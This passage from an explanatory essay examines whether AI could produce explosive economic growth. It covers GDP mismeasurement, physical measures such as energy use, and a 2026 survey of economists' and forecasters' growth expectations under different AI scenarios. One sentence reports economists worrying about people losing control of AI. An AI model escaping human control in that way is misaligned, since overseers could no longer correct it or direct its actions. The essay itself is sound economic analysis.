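The error would have to be very large, which is a better reason to agree with them. If output grew by 30% a year for a decade and statisticians recorded 5%, their figure for the final year would leave out almost nine tenths of output. Present errors are far smaller. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to America's "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official statistics (Fortune, 2025). That is about half a percent of GDP, or less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

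The discrepancies are larger when economists adjust AI's output for quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) reports that American AI computing capacity has grown by more than 200% a year and that AI output, adjusted for quality, has grown by more than 2,000%. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate, in a paper quoted by the newsletter Import AI, that the AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality.

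The sector accounts for only about 0.8% of American GDP, but its effect on measured growth would depend heavily on how often statisticians updated its weight. If they accepted the 2,600% figure and weighted it by the sector's share at the start of the year, AI would add about 21 percentage points to that year's growth. If they updated the share continuously and it stayed at 0.8%, AI would add only 0.8% × ln 27, or about 2.6 points. The 2,600% figure is also a doubtful measure of benefit, since people don't necessarily get 27 times as much value from AI when its quality-adjusted output rises 27-fold.

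If statisticians are as likely to overestimate growth as to underestimate it, their errors widen a forecast of measured growth. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that someone confident of explosive growth should lower their probability slightly, and someone confident that it won't happen should raise theirs. But their low rating for mismeasurement doesn't apply to Trammell's argument, in which GDP growth stays low even though statisticians make no errors.

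### Questions that stay well defined

A forecast of published GWP is well defined, however oddly economists construct the statistic. People in 2100 can check whether reported GWP ever exceeded 130% of its earlier peak, if the forecaster has specified how to calculate it. The forecaster should also specify whose spending counts. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI systems could own property and buy things for themselves, GWP would reflect their preferences too, and the AI systems might not care whether a person had made what they bought.

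It is less clear what the answer would tell us about living standards. Trammell imagines a list of possible goods in which the first grows by 5% a year, the second by half of 5%, the third by a third of 5%, and so on. The more of these goods people invent, the better off they are and the slower GDP grows. Within each possible future, richer countries would still have higher GDP at any given time and GDP would still rise over the centuries, so the familiar link between GDP and prosperity would hold. But that link wouldn't show which future was better.

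Questions about physical quantities avoid this problem because physical units don't depend on prices or the order of events. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use, chip production or military strength could surge even if human preferences kept GWP growth low. By their figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would take 26 years to reach that limit. Chip production is also easy to define as long as the forecaster chooses a unit, such as total computing capacity. Military strength is much harder to define because it has no natural unit and depends on the opponent.

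The distributions for these quantities could also have different shapes. Someone who thinks AI will either automate chip factories completely or stall well before that could expect two distinct outcomes for chip production. If they also thought new, slow-growing goods would make up most spending after full automation, their forecast for GWP could have a single peak.

Trammell recommends choosing the measure to suit the question. He would track energy use to see how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources, and combine interest rates with the value people put on their own lives to see how well off they are. He accepts that GDP growth may be a reasonable measure of how fast the world will seem to be changing, because what people spend money on roughly reflects what they pay attention to.

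## What surveys of economists and forecasters show

Clancy, Besiroglu, Davidson and Trammell have all studied explosive growth at length, so their forecasts may not be typical. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a wider group about a conventional measure, average annual US GDP growth over five years. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, in most cases from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

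Respondents first considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
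- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The rapid scenario is close to what most forecasts of explosive growth assume. But it describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
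|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI specialists | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The four groups gave similar averages, but answers varied more within groups than between them. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

### Growth in each scenario

Each figure below is the median of a group's answers. Brackets show the median 10th and 90th percentiles, which Karger and colleagues collected only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast.

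| Growth per year, 2025 to 2029 | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% (1.2 to 4.4) | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) |
| Public | 2.4% (1.0 to 3.9) | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% (2.0 to 6.0) |

| Growth per year, 2045 to 2049 | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
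|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI specialists | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 3.0% (1.0 to 5.0) | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

No group's median forecast for annual growth is close to 30%, even assuming that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The economists' median of 3.5% is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, although its population was growing faster then.

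The economists' main reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

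Some economists also worried that rapid progress could lead to war, social unrest or people losing control of AI, and one wrote that a catastrophe could reduce growth to zero. This helps explain why the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario range from only 1.0% at the 10th percentile to 7.0% at the 90th.

### Combining the scenarios into one forecast

The scenario forecasts can be combined into a mixture, with each weighted by its scenario's probability. For the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s, the centre of the mixture is 0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.14 × 3.5%, or about 2.6%. This is consistent with the 2.5% they gave when asked directly. The same calculation for the AI specialists gives 3.7%, compared with their direct answer of 3.0%. The two figures can differ because medians taken across different people don't have to add up.

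The rest of the calculation is illustrative and treats each scenario as a bell curve, whose 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The economists' overall range of 0.4% to 5.0% therefore implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and their range for the rapid scenario, 1.0% to 7.0%, implies about 2.3. Subtracting the rapid scenario's contribution from the overall variance leaves a standard deviation of about 1.6 for the slow and moderate scenarios together, centred on 2.4%.

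The resulting mixture has one peak, near 2.5%. Growth has a 91% chance of being under 5%, a 9% chance of being between 5% and 10%, and about a 0.04% chance of being above 10%. The rapid scenario makes the right-hand tail only a little thicker, because its centre is 1.1 percentage points above that of the other two. With the same probabilities and widths, a second peak would appear only if the rapid scenario were centred above about 8%.

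This is the forecast of a typical economist, and it leaves out the few who expect very high growth. Karger and colleagues also averaged the economists' probabilities, which includes them. In this average, the chance of growth above 10% in the late 2040s is 0.9% overall and 5.0% in the rapid scenario. The two scenario curves are wider, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.7, and their centres are only about one and a half points apart. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen therefore doesn't produce a second peak in the averaged forecast either.

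The AI specialists are the group most likely to have a combined forecast with two peaks, because they disagree about growth within the rapid scenario. A quarter of them expect growth of 3.1% or less in that scenario, and another quarter expect 10% or more. The quartiles don't show whether the specialists form two clusters or are spread evenly between those rates. The graph of their combined forecast doesn't show this either, because it puts all growth above 10% in a single bar.

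### Disagreement and uncertainty

Like quantile averages, the median 10th and 90th percentiles show how unsure a typical respondent is but not how much respondents disagree. A quarter of the economists put their central forecast for growth in the rapid scenario at 4.5% or more in both periods, and a quarter of the superforecasters put theirs at 5% or more. The investment newsletter Klement on Investing overlooked this disagreement in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, which reported that nobody except AI insiders expects growth above 4% even in the rapid case.

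Karger and colleagues split the variance of the combined forecast into four parts, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario. These are the results for the late 2040s:

| Source of variance | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.3% |
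| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty within each person's own forecast. The scenarios explain only about 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts. Their answers look very different from an invented example in the paper, in which two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% with rapid progress and 2% and 2.4% otherwise, with narrow ranges around each figure. In that example, the scenarios explain 89% of the variance, and both people's forecasts have two peaks.

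The scenarios account for 5% of the variance, and nearly all of that share reflects each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Disagreement between economists on that point accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quoted a summary that mistakenly attributed the 5% to disagreement about AI capabilities.

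### Whether AI or its effects divide forecasters

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement remains when people assume the same scenario for AI progress, so they think it is about what capable AI would do to the economy.

Disagreement is also larger in scenarios where AI is more capable. By their figures, differences between economists account for about 41% of the variance in the rapid scenario and 16% in the slower ones. For AI specialists, the shares are 48% and 30%. If everyone agreed that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, they would probably disagree about growth more than they do now.

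However, disagreement about AI progress can have little effect under this method, because the average economist thinks rapid progress would add only about 1.5 percentage points to growth. If two economists share that view but differ by ten percentage points on the probability of rapid progress, their growth forecasts differ by only about 0.15 points. If they instead thought rapid progress would raise growth from 3% to 30%, their forecasts would differ by 2.7 points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the people who expect AI to have very large effects.

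Some of the remaining disagreement may still come from different assumptions about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent might imagine AI that barely qualifies and another something far more capable. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much, because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios similarly. The most common departure was to assume faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

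### What three percentiles can miss

Respondents gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which show almost nothing about outcomes with a probability below 10%. If an economist's forecast for the rapid scenario were a bell curve centred on 3.5% growth, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the three answers would be about 0.5%, 3.5% and 6.5%. If the same economist also gave growth of 30% a probability of 6%, the answers would be 0.6%, 3.7% and 7.5%. A reader could not tell from the second set of answers that the economist thought explosive growth was a real possibility.

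Karger and colleagues then fit a bell curve to each person's answers, which always gives one peak per scenario. Their method can exclude people whose overall forecasts have two peaks. Suppose someone gives rapid progress an 8% chance and expects growth of about 20% if it happens and about 2.5%, give or take a percentage point, if it doesn't. Their overall 90th percentile would be only about 4.5%, because nearly all the fast outcomes lie above it. A bell curve fitted to their overall answers would therefore be too narrow to include the rapid scenario. Working backwards from this curve, the researchers would get a negative variance for the slower scenarios, treat the answers as inconsistent and leave that person out of the variance analysis.

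They excluded about 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s and 40% of the public's on these grounds. Many of these respondents may have answered carelessly, and the paper acknowledges that its choice of curve could explain some of the exclusions. But without those forecasts, the published results can't rule out a small second peak at very high growth rates. They do show that most economists give explosive growth less than a 10% chance in the rapid scenario, since three-quarters of them put their 90th percentile for annual growth at 10% or lower. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% is higher, although his condition was more demanding.

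Growth above 15% appears mainly in the AI specialists' answers. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them put their 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at 15.9% or more. If each of these specialists gives growth above 15% at least a 10% chance, the group's average probability is at least 2.5%. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap probably makes the AI specialists appear to agree more than they do.

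The scenarios also specify only what AI is like in 2030, while the later forecasts cover growth 15 to 20 years after that. AI that progresses slowly until 2030 could still surpass people by 2040, so the forecasts for the slow scenario may include some growth from very capable AI. This would bring the centres of the scenarios' growth forecasts closer together and make a second peak less likely, even if respondents expected such AI to have a large effect whenever it arrived.

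### Who took part

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The economists who took part were younger than those invited, and a larger share were European. Correcting for experience and location changed the results little, but the researchers couldn't correct for interest in AI or willingness to spend eight hours on a survey. The small samples also make the medians uncertain. The 95% interval for median growth in the rapid scenario in the late 2040s is 3% to 4% for economists and 3.5% to 7% for AI specialists.

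The survey's website also displayed historical growth rates prominently, and the paper suggests that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts thought more about how the future might differ from the past. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh problems such as an ageing population. Some questioned whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, since it was unclear whether it would include economic activity in space or whether the United States would still exist.

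### More recent surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys the same people about AI. In February and early March 2026, it put a shorter version of the questions to 231 experts, including 54 economists. Karger and colleagues compare the results for the late 2040s:

| | Main survey | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' median probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
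| Economists' overall growth forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Economists' growth forecast, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI specialists' growth forecast, rapid scenario | 5.3% | 6.0% |

The higher probability of rapid progress might mean that experts raised their expectations as AI improved, though the two surveys asked different people. If economists have underestimated AI progress, correcting that alone would hardly change their growth forecasts. Based on the main survey's medians, even an economist who was certain of rapid progress would expect growth of only 3.5%. To forecast explosive growth, they would also have to believe that the economy can put such AI to use faster than they now expect.

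The panel also included 51 computer scientists, whose median forecast for the rapid scenario was 5.5%. The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, in which American growth reaches 15% in 2030, is far above what most of these experts expect, but a quarter of all 231 experts had a central forecast of 10% or more if AI progresses rapidly.

Later surveys of economists have asked vaguer questions. The Financial Times surveyed 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States in October 2026, and 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries over the next ten years, 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *金融時報調查*. Most expected no lasting rise in unemployment, according to 林's *英媒調查*, a Hong Kong news report on the same survey. In the World Economic Forum's September survey of chief economists, 69% expected meaningful productivity gains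 within a year, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026).

An economist could agree with both statements whether they expected AI to add one percentage point to growth or twenty. The Financial Times survey suggests the smaller figure, because its respondents expected AI's benefits to spread as those of electricity and computers did. For scale, 聯合新聞網 cites World Bank figures showing that global productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, and would average about 0.8% this decade without a major technological change. AI could reverse that decline by adding 0.6 points a year.
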